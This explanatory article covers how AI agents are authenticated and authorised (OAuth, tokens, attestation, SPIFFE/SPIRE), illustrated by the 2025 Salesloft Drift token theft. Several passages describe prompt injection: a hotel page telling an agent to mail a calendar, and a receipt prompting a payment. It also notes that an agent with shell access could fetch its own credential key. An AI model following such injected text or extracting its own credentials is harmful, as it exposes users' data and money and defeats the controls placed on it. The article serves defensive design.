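# Identity and authorisation for autonomous AI agents, with human approval and device attestation

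## How software proves who it is and what it may do

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions through tools. It might search a mailbox, change a file in a code repository or pay for a train ticket. Most of these actions reach a system that somebody else runs, and that system has to decide whether to allow them. Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that deals with such decisions. Most of its mechanisms are older than language models, and engineers built them for people using browsers and for programs whose behaviour a developer had fixed in advance. An agent fits neither description well. It is a program, but nobody has specified in advance what it will do, and it usually acts on the authority of another person or organisation, called its principal.

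### Authentication, authorisation, delegation and approval

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to book her a trip to Lisbon. The assistant can search the web for flights without anyone's permission, but it needs permission to read Ana's calendar. Before the calendar service answers, it has to check that the request comes from the assistant and that the person who connected the assistant is Ana. Authentication is checking who or what is making a request, and authorisation is then deciding whether to allow that request from that requester.

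Ana delegates when she gives the assistant part of her authority, such as permission to read her calendar and spend up to 400 euros on a fare, and the assistant acts under its own identity. If she gave it her password instead, it would act as Ana, which security engineers call impersonation. The airline would see only Ana, and nobody could tell from its logs whether a person or a program bought the wrong ticket. Approval is narrower than delegation because Ana reviews and confirms one particular flight at one particular price.

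How well a limit holds depends on who enforces it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar holiday booking and compares two ways to pay. Ana could type her card number into the conversation and tell the assistant to keep to a budget, but the budget would hold only as long as the model followed instructions and nobody tricked it. Or the booking service could store the card and refuse any charge above the limit, whatever the assistant requested. A permission also covers only what it was given for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a research survey, points out that access to a document need not include authority to send it on. Permission to read Ana's calendar does not by itself allow an assistant to paste it into a message to a hotel.

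### An OAuth authorisation, step by step

People usually give a program part of their authority online through OAuth 2.0, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) starts from the earlier practice of giving third-party programs the user's password. Each program had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained access to everything the password protected. To cut off one program, Ana had to change her password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one of them exposed her whole account.

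OAuth puts a separate system, the authorisation server, between Ana and the program. It issues access tokens, short pieces of data that a program shows to a service with each request. If Ana's calendar company runs such a server, connecting the assistant goes like this:

1. The assistant sends Ana's browser to the authorisation server. The link carries the assistant's client identifier (its registered name), the permissions it wants, a return address, and a random value that the assistant will look for in the reply as a guard against forgeries.
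2. Ana signs in on the authorisation server's own page, so the assistant never sees her password. A consent screen lists what the assistant wants, and she allows or refuses it.
3. If she allows it, the server sends her browser back to the return address with an authorisation code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most. If anyone tries to use it again, the server must refuse and should revoke the tokens it has already issued for that code.
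4. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorisation server and authenticates itself, for instance with a secret from its registration. The server checks that it issued the code to this client and that the return address matches.
5. The server replies with an access token and its lifetime, which in Hardt's example is 3,600 seconds, or one hour. It may add a refresh token, which the assistant can later exchange for a new access token with the same permissions or fewer.
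6. The assistant attaches the access token to each request to the calendar service, which checks it and answers.

Issuing a code first keeps the access token out of the browser, where other software might get at it, and lets the server authenticate the assistant as well as Ana. Hardt also defines a shorter route in which a program, with no person involved, presents its own credentials and gets a token for resources it controls or has arranged to use. A nightly backup job might work this way.

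The named permissions on a token are its scope. The standard defines a scope as a list of words, such as "calendar.read", separated by spaces, and each authorisation server decides which words exist. The server can grant less than the program asked for if it reports the difference. Ana cannot use this basic format to express "one return flight to Lisbon for under 400 euros" unless the airline has defined a word for it, and many scopes cover broad classes of operation. Most access tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Thieves exploited this in 2025 when they took Salesloft Drift's tokens.

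### What a token contains

OAuth leaves the format of the token open. Many authorisation servers issue a JSON Web Token, a small block of named fields with a digital signature attached. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardised the fields. Ana's token might look like this:

| Field | What it records | Ana's token |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The server that issued the token | The calendar company's authorisation server |
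| sub (subject) | The person whose resources are at stake, or the program itself if no person is involved | Ana's account number |
| aud (audience) | The service that should accept the token | The calendar service |
| iat and exp | Times of issue and expiry | 14:00 and 15:00 today |
| client_id | The program that obtained the token | The assistant's registered name |
| jti | A unique number for this token | A long random string |
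| scope | The permissions | calendar.read |

When the assistant presents the token, the calendar service checks that the token names the expected issuer, lists the service in its audience field, has a signature that verifies with the issuer's keys and has not expired. The service must reject a token that fails any of these checks. The audience check stops a token for Ana's calendar from working at her bank.

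The service can do all of this without contacting the authorisation server. That saves time, but a token may keep working until it expires, even if Ana has changed her mind. Bertocci requires an expiry time but sets no maximum. The sample token in the specification lasts about 245 days if its two timestamps are taken literally.

### Federation and attestation

Ana may have no account at the company that books her flights, but she can still sign in through federation, in which one organisation's systems accept identities that another organisation vouches for. If her employer has a federation arrangement with the booking company, Ana signs in at the employer's identity provider, the system that vouches for her. It sends the booking company a signed statement about the sign-in, and the booking company opens a session for her without handling her password. The *Common Federation Requirements*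 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) require a prior trust agreement that specifies, among other things, who may decide to release a user's details. In services for the public, this is normally the user. In a company it is the employer, which decides for all its staff through a list of permitted services, so an employee may never see a consent screen. The requirements also say that a service must interpret a user's identifier together with the identity provider that issued it, since two providers may each have a user number 1042.

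A sign-in establishes who is asking, but not what condition their machine is in. Attestation provides signed evidence, usually rooted in a hardware chip, about a key, a device or the software running on it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a device (the attester) that produces evidence about itself, a verifier that checks the evidence against reference values and a policy, and a relying party, such as a bank's server, that uses the result to decide whether to deal with the device. The device gathers the evidence as it starts. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before running it, the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel, and no layer may alter its own measurement. The paper distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the device, from trust, a choice the relying party makes. Even if a verifier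 confirms that a machine is running exactly the intended agent software, the bank still has to decide whether that is reason enough to accept the agent's next transfer.

### Where agents break the design

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes what these mechanisms lack. It is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind OpenID Connect, a sign-in layer on top of OAuth. The paper finds that OAuth works well when one agent uses several tools inside one company while its user waits for the result, because everyone there relies on the same identity provider and administrators can manage permissions centrally. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools and data, originally had no authentication, but its developers have since adopted OAuth 2.1, a stricter revision of OAuth. Problems arise when an agent crosses into another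 organisation's systems, works unattended for long periods or serves several people at once.

A consent screen relies on somebody knowing beforehand what the program will do. The developer of a calendar app knows which requests each button triggers and can ask for a matching scope, but an agent receives a goal and picks its actions at run time. Zhou and Zhang point out that different routes to one goal can need different permissions. Ana's assistant could take her travel dates from the calendar, find them in old mail, or pass her documents to an outside service that extracts them. Whoever sets the scope beforehand must either cover every plausible route or accept repeated requests for consent. South gives the example of an analyst who tells an advertising agent to reallocate a budget to get more clicks. The agent can then make hundreds of requests within seconds to pause campaigns, adjust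 bids and move funds, and people who face so many prompts start approving them without reading. South would replace the prompts with preset limits that the service enforces, such as a budget and a list of approved targets.

Agents also work after the user has left. OAuth allows this, since a program with a refresh token can continue in the user's absence, and South and colleagues count such continued access among the key requirements behind OAuth. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) is therefore only partly right that OAuth presumes a person who is present to consent. The basic flow does lack a way to ask an absent person for something new. An agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee, another of South's examples, may need approval for a signing bonus above the policy limit when no manager has a browser open to show a consent screen. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication,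 a later OpenID standard, handles this by sending the request to the person's own device. An approval can also become outdated before the agent acts on it. Zhou and Zhang describe a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's details change or somebody withdraws the approval behind it. A check made only at the start of the job would miss either change.

The basic OAuth flow covers a single step, from a user to a client, but agents can start other agents. If Ana's assistant gives the hotel search to a second agent, which gives the payment to a third, the hotel needs to trace the request back to Ana and know that no step expanded the permission. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain do both.

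An agent can also be misled by the text it reads, because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream, whereas conventional software keeps them apart. A hotel's web page can therefore contain a hidden instruction to mail Ana's calendar to a stranger, and the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. Bertocci's checks would not catch it, because the signature, issuer, audience and expiry are all valid, and so is the scope if the assistant is allowed to send mail. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, current mechanisms authenticate the container and not the content. They establish which program is making the request but give no assurance about what it will do next. Zhou and Zhang propose that such text may inform an agent's decisions but must not authorise anything. Under this rule, a trusted directory can supply the address of a recipient Ana has approved, but a web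 page cannot add a recipient. Enforcing the rule requires tracking where each piece of information came from, and an OAuth token does not help with that.

Even when an agent behaves well, services often log its requests as if the user had made them. South's remedy is a token that identifies the user in the subject field and the agent in a separate "act" (actor) field. This does not help with agents that click through websites as a person would, because they bypass the controls on programmatic access. It also does not settle whom an agent acts for in a group. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, and it may repeat that data to colleagues who have no right to see it.

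People in the field disagree about how much has to be rebuilt. Otsuka and colleagues write that identity systems for humans have "collapsed" under agents and that designers must start again from first principles. South thinks the existing foundation is worth building on, and the scores Otsuka and colleagues give existing standards support that view. They rate OAuth 2.0 "partial" because it handles one step of delegation well, and SAML, a sign-in standard tied to browser sessions, is the only protocol they fail outright. Part of the problem is also that many organisations do not give agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, fixed secrets that do not distinguish one agent from another.

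### Proposals from 2024 and 2025

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed an identifier for every instance of an AI system, an instance being roughly one user's chat session. They compared it to an aircraft's tail number, which inspectors can use to look up maintenance and incident history. An AI system's ID would similarly let people find its deployer, documentation and any past incidents. They argued that existing credentials were too coarse for this. An API token identifies a user or a device to one service, a user account lumps together everything that the user's AI systems do, and an attacker can copy an AI system's name into any request. They expected attackers to forge IDs or attach genuine ones to their own instances. They recommended only limited experiments, especially where AI systems move money or contact people, and continued access for instances without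 an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (January 2025) took up the proposal, calling the identifiers agent IDs, and also warned that thieves could steal them and that attackers could use leaked activity logs to find valuable targets.

An ID shows which instance is acting, but it doesn't necessarily show whom the instance is acting for or within what limits. South and colleagues, also in January 2025, combined three tokens to provide both. The first describes the user, as in an ordinary sign-in, and the second describes the agent. The third is a delegation token signed by the user, which refers to the other two and can state what the delegation covers, when it expires and how to revoke it. A service that trusts the identity provider can check all three before it grants access.

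South and colleagues did not think plain-language instructions were reliable enough to enforce limits on an agent's scope by themselves. They proposed that a user write, for example, that an agent may work in one project's directories but not in the financial folders. A language model would translate this into formal access rules, and the user would correct and confirm them. Ordinary software would then enforce the rules, so an agent manipulated by a malicious web page could still open only what they allow. They left the question of how dependably a model would make the translation to later work. Nagabhushanaradhya's *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) followed that autumn with rules for chains of agents. No party in a chain may pass on more permission than it holds, and services must validate the whole chain.

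### Six questions

Six questions apply to any agent that handles somebody's mail, code or money, and they also apply to a stolen token, a payment protocol or a lawsuit.

- Who is acting? A client identifier names an application, of which thousands of copies may be running.
- For whom? The subject field of a token can record this, though a service can tell principal from agent only if the agent has an identity of its own.
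- With what permission? The scope is part of the answer, along with any limits that the service itself enforces.
- On what machine? An ordinary OAuth token has no field for this, and attestation can fill the gap.
- With whose approval? It may be a consent screen from months ago, an employer's list of permitted services or a person's confirmation of this very action.
- How can someone withdraw the permission? A token can expire, or an administrator can revoke it. South treats removal of the agent's identity as a separate step, because an agent that has lost its tokens but kept its registration and trust relationships remains a dormant threat.

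## The 2025 theft of Salesloft Drift's access tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors' questions and let them get in touch. Its owner, the sales software company Salesloft, let customers connect Drift to the systems where they kept their records. The main one was Salesforce, where companies store contacts, sales and support tickets, but Drift could also connect to Google Workspace mailboxes, Slack and other services. An administrator set up the Salesforce connection by signing in to Salesforce and authorising Drift, much as Ana did with her calendar, and Drift kept the resulting tokens. By the summer of 2025, Salesloft's servers held working tokens for hundreds of companies, and in August a thief used them.

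### What the thief took

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate. According to the findings on Clari/Salesloft's security page, the *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting service GitHub between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. The intruder did not need to deceive Drift's language model at any of these steps.

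Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the thefts from Salesforce ran from about 8 August to at least 18 August. The thief exported support cases, account and user records and sales opportunities, then searched them for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues think these credentials were the main goal. Salesloft at first said, wrongly, that the breach did not affect customers without a Salesforce connection. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The software company Elastic found that one of its mailboxes had been exposed in this way, though its Salesforce data was untouched.

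The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and a Google analyst told The Record that there were at least 700 victims. How much each of them lost is less clear.

Cloudflare (2025), which provides network and security services for websites, published a timeline of its case. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August, then spent several days counting records, studying how the support system worked and looking up the limits on requests. On 17 August the thief returned from a different network address and exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in bulk between 11:11:56 and 11:15:18. The thief deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. Customers sometimes paste keys into support tickets, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It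 replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. Cloudflare learned that it was a victim when the two companies told it on 23 August, and two days later it disabled Drift's user account and revoked the integration's credentials. Google announced on 28 August that it had revoked the Drift Email tokens. Salesloft took the whole product offline from 5 to 16 September and replaced the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. Salesloft could not invalidate API keys this way, so customers who had connected Drift through them had to revoke each key themselves in each connected service.

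### Why the requests looked legitimate

*OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares a bearer token to cash, because whoever holds it can use it. Salesforce could tell from a Drift token which integration it belonged to, which customer had authorised it and what it allowed. These details were still correct when the thief presented the token, and an administrator really had approved the connection. Salesforce therefore handled the requests as Drift's, and Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in its core platform that would explain the breach. A bearer token identifies the integration, but not who is using it or on what machine.

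The network address behind a connection could help show whether Drift or the thief was using a token. Clari/Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of addresses and that they should treat a successful connection from anywhere else as suspect. The thief worked from rented cloud servers and through Tor, a network that conceals where a connection starts. The identity company Okta already limited its Salesforce account to connections from approved addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that attempts to open the account with a stolen Drift token failed for this reason. Okta would like to apply the rule everywhere, but many software vendors do not offer it. The rule also checks only where a connection comes from, so it would not have stopped a thief who sent requests through Drift's own servers.

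Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss no matter who held the token. Cloudflare used Drift so that website visitors could contact it, but the connection also allowed a bulk export of support cases. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each integration only the access it needs.

### Short lifetimes

The simplest way to make a stolen token less useful is to have it expire sooner. SPIFFE, a system for giving programs their own identities, uses short-lived credentials for this reason. Larsen and colleagues do not give the lifetimes of the access tokens stolen in the Drift case. Shorter lifetimes might not have helped much, because the thief also took refresh tokens from Salesloft and might have been able to use them to replace expired access tokens.

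OAuth requires a client with its own credentials, called a confidential client, to authenticate itself whenever it uses a refresh token. A hosted product like Drift would normally be a confidential client, so the intruder would also have needed Drift's client secret to use a stolen refresh token. Mandiant found that the intruder took secrets from environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep such credentials, but its published summary does not specify which secrets. If the client secret was among them, the intruder could have kept obtaining new access tokens, so limiting each one to five minutes would have hindered the attack only slightly.

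### Tokens bound to a key

A stronger remedy makes the token useless without a second item that never travels with it. The client holds a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs messages with the private key, which it keeps to itself, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, standardised one way of tying a token to such a pair. Had Drift and Salesforce used it, a request would have gone as follows:

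1. Drift asks the authorisation server for an access token and attaches a proof, a small message signed with its private key. The proof contains the public key, the address and type of the request (for instance, a request to read data), the time and a unique number.
2. The authorisation server checks the proof and issues a token bound to that public key. It can do this by writing a hash of the key, a short fingerprint, into the token.
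3. Drift signs a new proof for every request to Salesforce. This one also contains a hash of the access token, so nobody can combine the proof with a different token.
4. Salesforce checks that the signature is valid, that the address and type match the request, that the proof is recent and that the hash matches the token. It also checks that the key in the proof is the one to which the server bound the token.
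5. If any check fails, Salesforce refuses the request.

A thief who intercepts a proof can at most repeat the same type of request to the same address, and only for the seconds or minutes that the service accepts it. The service can prevent this by recording the unique numbers of the proofs it receives. The signature does not cover the body of a request, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect it. According to Flanagan, the engineers who maintain OAuth discussed an alternative in September 2026 that would use standard signatures on web requests.

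Mutual TLS makes the proof part of the connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and usually only the server presents a certificate. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the client presents one too and proves, while the connection opens, that it holds the matching private key. The authorisation server writes a hash of the certificate into the token. When the client calls a service, the service compares that hash with the certificate on the current connection and rejects the request if they differ. Because the service must ask for the certificate before it receives any token, its operator has to decide in advance where to require one. That is awkward for programs that run in a browser but would have been manageable for a server product like Drift.

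With either method, the service that receives the token has to check the binding. Fett and colleagues expect that a service unaware of DPoP would accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token. Salesloft could not have fixed the problem alone, because Salesforce, Google and every other connected company would also have had to enforce the binding.

### Three stolen tokens compared

Cloudflare's timeline allows a rough comparison, which assumes that the authorisation server issued a token just before the thief's first login, at 22:14 on 12 August, and that the thief had already copied it. The comparison also assumes that the revocation of 20 August took effect at once.

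| Stolen token | Thief has only the access token | Thief also has the refresh token and Drift's client secret |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day bearer token | Works until the revocation on 20 August, or until 10 November if nobody notices | The same, with renewal possible after 10 November if nobody notices |
| Five-minute bearer token | Works until 22:19 on 12 August | Thief renews it until 20 August |
| 90-day token bound to a key with DPoP | Does not work | Thief obtains new tokens until 20 August |

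The 90-day token remains valid throughout the attack, including the export on 17 August. The five-minute token would have expired while the thief was still looking around, but that might not have saved the data. On 17 August the thief took less than four minutes from login to finished export, so someone who already knew the layout could have done everything with one fresh token. The key-bound token stops even a fast thief who lacks the key.

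The last cell of the table follows from how the DPoP standard treats refresh tokens. DPoP binds a refresh token to a key only for clients that have no credentials of their own. For confidential clients, such as Drift, it relies on the client's usual authentication. A thief with Drift's refresh token and client secret could therefore sign a proof with a new key and receive an access token bound to that key. Mutual TLS could prevent this if Drift also used its certificate to authenticate, because the thief would then need the certificate's private key to get new access tokens.

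The protection then depends on where that private key is stored. The intruder was inside Drift's cloud environment and would probably have taken a key stored in a file next to the tokens. Hardware that never releases the key prevents copying, but Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can run code in the client's environment can still use the hardware to sign proofs while the client is online. The attacker can also prepare proofs with future dates and use them later from elsewhere, unless the server requires each proof to include an unpredictable value that it recently supplied. At Drift, a hardware key would have forced the thief to keep working through Salesloft's systems, where Salesloft had some chance of noticing, instead of copying the tokens and using them elsewhere.

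### Revocation and shared signals

A company that discovers a stolen token has to tell everyone who might accept it. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending signed security notices between organisations' systems. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines specific notices, such as one saying that a provider has ended a user's session. The receiving system can then cut off access without waiting for a token to expire or somebody to read an email. Okta, which sells identity products and helps to develop these standards, argues that shared signals and a common method of revocation would have let companies cut off the Drift tokens everywhere at once.

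Such a notice could have reached Cloudflare on 20 August instead of 23 August and prompted Google to disable Drift Email about a week earlier. This probably would not have saved any data, because Cloudflare saw no activity after 17 August and the mailbox access that Google reported took place on 9 August. Salesloft revoked the Salesforce connections on the day it detected the problem, but by then the thief had been exporting data for about twelve days. Signals from customers might have helped more. Okta found the failed attempts in its logs only after hearing about the breach, and an automatic warning to Salesloft that somebody was using a Drift token from an unapproved address might have started the investigation sooner.

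### Token thefts in 2026

In spring 2026 an intruder broke into the cloud environment of Context.ai, which makes an AI tool. The company said the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). In June a thief took tokens from Klue, a market intelligence service, that gave access to customers' accounts at Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and other platforms, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026) found that the thief was already querying customers' data by the time Klue warned them.

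In both cases the thief copied tokens from a vendor and used them on another company's systems. The simpler explanation is that these were still bearer tokens, which are not bound to keys. Otherwise, the thief must also have obtained the keys or client credentials. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers were still harvesting AI access tokens in November, this time to run language models on their victims' accounts.

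## Hardware proof of an agent's machine with SPIFFE and SPIRE

Drift identified itself to other companies' services with keys that Salesloft kept in its cloud environment. An intruder who copies such a key can often use it from anywhere. Some companies avoid this problem by not storing keys with their server programs. Each program starts without a secret and receives a short-lived credential only after other software checks which program it is and which machine it is running on. Engineers developed this method for ordinary software, and some now want to use it for AI agents.

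### Agents as workloads

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that an agent should be treated as a workload, meaning a running program that needs its own identity. The six authors work at Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The text is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that lasts at most six months. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), has since adopted the draft and replaced it with one of its own, so details may change.

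The draft defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly exchanges text with a language model and uses tools until the model or the workload's own logic ends the task. Under this definition, the model is one of several outside services that the workload calls, and the workload, not the model, has to authenticate itself. Kasselman and colleagues propose no new protocol. They think separate groups keep inventing identity schemes for agents without knowing the existing standards, and that these schemes will not work together.

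Under their rules each agent has exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE identifier. SPIFFE stands for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, and its identifiers have the form spiffe://trust-domain/path. Suppose Ana's employer runs an agent that processes expense claims on one of its servers. The agent's identifier might be spiffe://employer.example/agents/expenses, where "employer.example" names the organisation whose systems confirm the agent's identity and "/agents/expenses" names the agent.

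Anyone can type such a name, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the name to a cryptographic key. SPIFFE calls these credentials SVIDs (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Documents) and defines three formats:

- An X.509-SVID is a certificate, which the agent can use for mutual TLS.
- A JWT-SVID is a signed bearer token with no key of its own.
- A WIT-SVID is a signed token that contains a public key. The agent has to prove that it holds the matching private key.

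A certificate works well when the agent connects directly to a service, but many companies put a proxy in between. The proxy ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens another, so the service receives only the proxy's certificate. With a WIT-SVID, the agent can instead sign each request, and the signature passes through the proxy unchanged. One of the two signing methods WIMSE is developing also covers a digest of the request's content, which DPoP does not.

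Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity. The keys work for anyone who holds them, do not identify the agent, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. Another rule is that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because prompt injection could make it disclose them. In the expense agent, the model would choose an action and the software around it would attach the credential. A receipt with hidden instructions could not then make the model disclose the credential, but it could still make the model request a payment, and the software would attach a valid credential to that request.

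Permission still comes from OAuth. The agent authenticates to the authorisation server with its SVID instead of a stored client secret. The access token it receives names the agent as the client and, if the agent is acting for Ana, names her as the subject. A service that passes a request between its own internal programs can swap this token for a narrower one that fixes the details of a single transaction, so someone who found the narrower token in a log could not use it to pay a larger amount.

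Kasselman and colleagues also say that a confirmation inside the agent's own window is not enough to authorise an action. If the expense agent asks Ana to confirm a payment there, the authorisation server must still issue a grant. They suggest Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a standard that sends a request to a person's own device, but concede that it does not fit well when the agent needs confirmation partway through a task.

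### Proving which machine it is

SPIRE is open-source software that issues SVIDs. An organisation runs a central SPIRE Server and installs a program called the SPIRE Agent (not an AI agent) on every machine. The server stores registration entries, each pairing a SPIFFE identifier with the properties that a machine and a process must have to receive it. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, SPIRE checks the machine first and then the process.

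On a cloud machine, the SPIRE Agent can present an identity document from the cloud provider, which the SPIRE Server confirms with the provider. Ana's employer owns its server, so it can instead use the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds cryptographic keys and signs with them without releasing the private ones. Each TPM has an endorsement key that identifies the chip, usually with a certificate from the manufacturer. Before SPIRE can use the chip, the employer creates a second key in it, the device key, and issues a device certificate for that key with a name such as "server 42".

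SPIRE has a built-in plugin for machines prepared in this way. Juneja, in *Device & Workload Authentication using TPM, SPIRE & Envoy*, explains that the machine must prove both that it possesses the device key and that the key resides in a genuine TPM. SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity*, the documentation of a commercial product from Defakto, describes the same kind of exchange in more detail:

1. The SPIRE Agent sends the device certificate and the public part of the endorsement key. The server checks that the employer issued the certificate and that it accepts the chip, either because a trusted manufacturer vouches for it or because the employer has listed it.
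2. The TPM creates a fresh attestation key and uses it to certify that the device key is in the same chip. A machine that has only a copy of the certificate fails here, because its own chip does not hold the device key.
3. The server sends a random number, and the TPM signs it with the device key, which shows that the SPIRE Agent can use that key.
4. The server encrypts a secret so that only a chip holding both the endorsement key and the new attestation key can recover it. The SPIRE Agent has the TPM decrypt the secret and sends it back.
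5. The server issues the SPIRE Agent an SVID of its own and sends it the registration entries for that machine.

The fourth step is needed because software could imitate a TPM and produce the statement in the second step. Decrypting the secret ties the attestation key to a real chip, and the device key is already tied to the attestation key. SPIRE's code documentation on pkg.go.dev lists a separate function for each link.

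The exchange proves that the machine is server 42, but not that it is free of malicious software. SPIRL's product records names, serial numbers and fingerprints from the certificates, along with the chip's maker, model and firmware version, but nothing about the operating system. A TPM can store measurements of the software that the machine loaded at startup, but this challenge does not use them, so a server with malicious code in its kernel would still pass.

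In the terms of RFC 9334, the IETF's remote attestation architecture, the machine is the attester and the SPIRE Server is the verifier. The server is also the first relying party, because it uses the result to decide whether to issue a credential. The company's payment service relies on the result indirectly. It receives the SVID and normally none of the evidence behind it, so it depends on the employer having set up the checks well.

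An agent can follow every rule in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and hold a valid credential without any hardware proof. The evidence can come from hardware, but it can also be an assertion by the operator, and no particular method is required. In March 2026 the draft had a separate section on attestation, which Kasselman and colleagues compared to checking a person's identity before opening an account. By July they had moved this material into the section on issuing credentials and renamed it "posture assessment".

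### Identifying the process and renewing its credential

When the expense agent starts, it requests a credential from the SPIRE Agent on its machine over a local connection. It does not need a password, because the SPIRE Agent gets the caller's process number from the operating system kernel and looks up that process's properties, such as its user account, file path, container image or place in a Kubernetes cluster. The SPIRE Agent compares these properties with the registration entries and returns the matching SVID.

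The strength of this check depends on the properties the employer has chosen. If the entry lists only a user account, any program running under that account receives the expense agent's identity. An entry that names the container image is stricter. In both cases, the machine's own system software supplies the facts, so an intruder who controls the kernel can falsify them.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* documents a command that fetches a credential and writes it to a file. If the expense agent can run shell commands under its own user account, and the registration entry checks only that account, the model could run this command and read the key. That would break Kasselman and colleagues' rule, even though SPIRE had worked as designed. To prevent this, the employer could run the agent's commands in a separate container that cannot reach the SPIRE Agent. It could also give the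 credential to a proxy. Juneja describes how the proxy Envoy gets certificates from SPIRE and opens mutual TLS connections for an application without changes to the application's code.

SPIRE also gives the same identifier to every process that matches the same entry. If the employer runs forty copies of the expense agent under identical conditions, a service cannot tell them apart by their identifiers. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts the framework to platforms that host many agent instances for each customer.

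By default, the SPIRE Agent replaces a certificate halfway through its lifetime, so it would renew a one-hour certificate after thirty minutes. Kasselman and colleagues regard short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation. To cut off the expense agent, an administrator can delete its registration entry. The SPIRE Agent checks for changes every five seconds by default, so it would soon stop renewing the certificate. The current certificate would still work until it expired, unless each service blocked it separately.

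Very short certificate lifetimes make every agent dependent on the SPIRE Server, because an agent loses its identity if the server is still down when its certificate expires. A SPIRE setting keeps at least 24 hours of validity in reserve on each certificate, but only if the total lifetime is at least 12 hours longer than the reserve. A company that wants this protection therefore has to issue certificates that last at least 36 hours, and a thief could use a newly issued one for all of that time.

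The TPM does not prevent such a theft, because it protects the server's device key, not the key that SPIRE gives the expense agent. Kasselman and colleagues recommend keeping agents' keys in hardware where possible but do not require it. If Drift had used SPIRE, and the connected services had accepted its credentials, the intruder would have found keys that soon expired instead of a long-lived client secret. But as with a hardware key, an intruder running code as Drift could still have obtained new credentials from Salesloft's machines.

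### Confidential computing and its physical limits

In the TPM example, the employer has to trust the kernel and everyone who can change it. If the agent runs on a rented cloud machine, that includes the cloud company. Confidential computing reduces the number of people the employer has to trust. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and isolates it from the host, so an administrator of the host cannot simply read the agent's data or change its code. The hardware also computes a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report containing it. A customer can check that the hash matches the expected one and that the signature traces back to the chip maker or, for some systems, to the cloud provider.

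*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a proposal called the Trusted Agent Platform, which puts several agents in one confidential virtual machine and combines their measurements into a single attested identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, which lets agents on Intel and AMD hardware verify each other.

The signed report is reliable only if the key that signs it stays secret. In October 2025 researchers published an attack that obtained such a key from an Intel server whose attestation status was fully trusted. The attack, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), uses a device that observes traffic between the processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The processors they tested encrypt the same data at the same memory address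 identically each time, so patterns in the encrypted traffic revealed the key.

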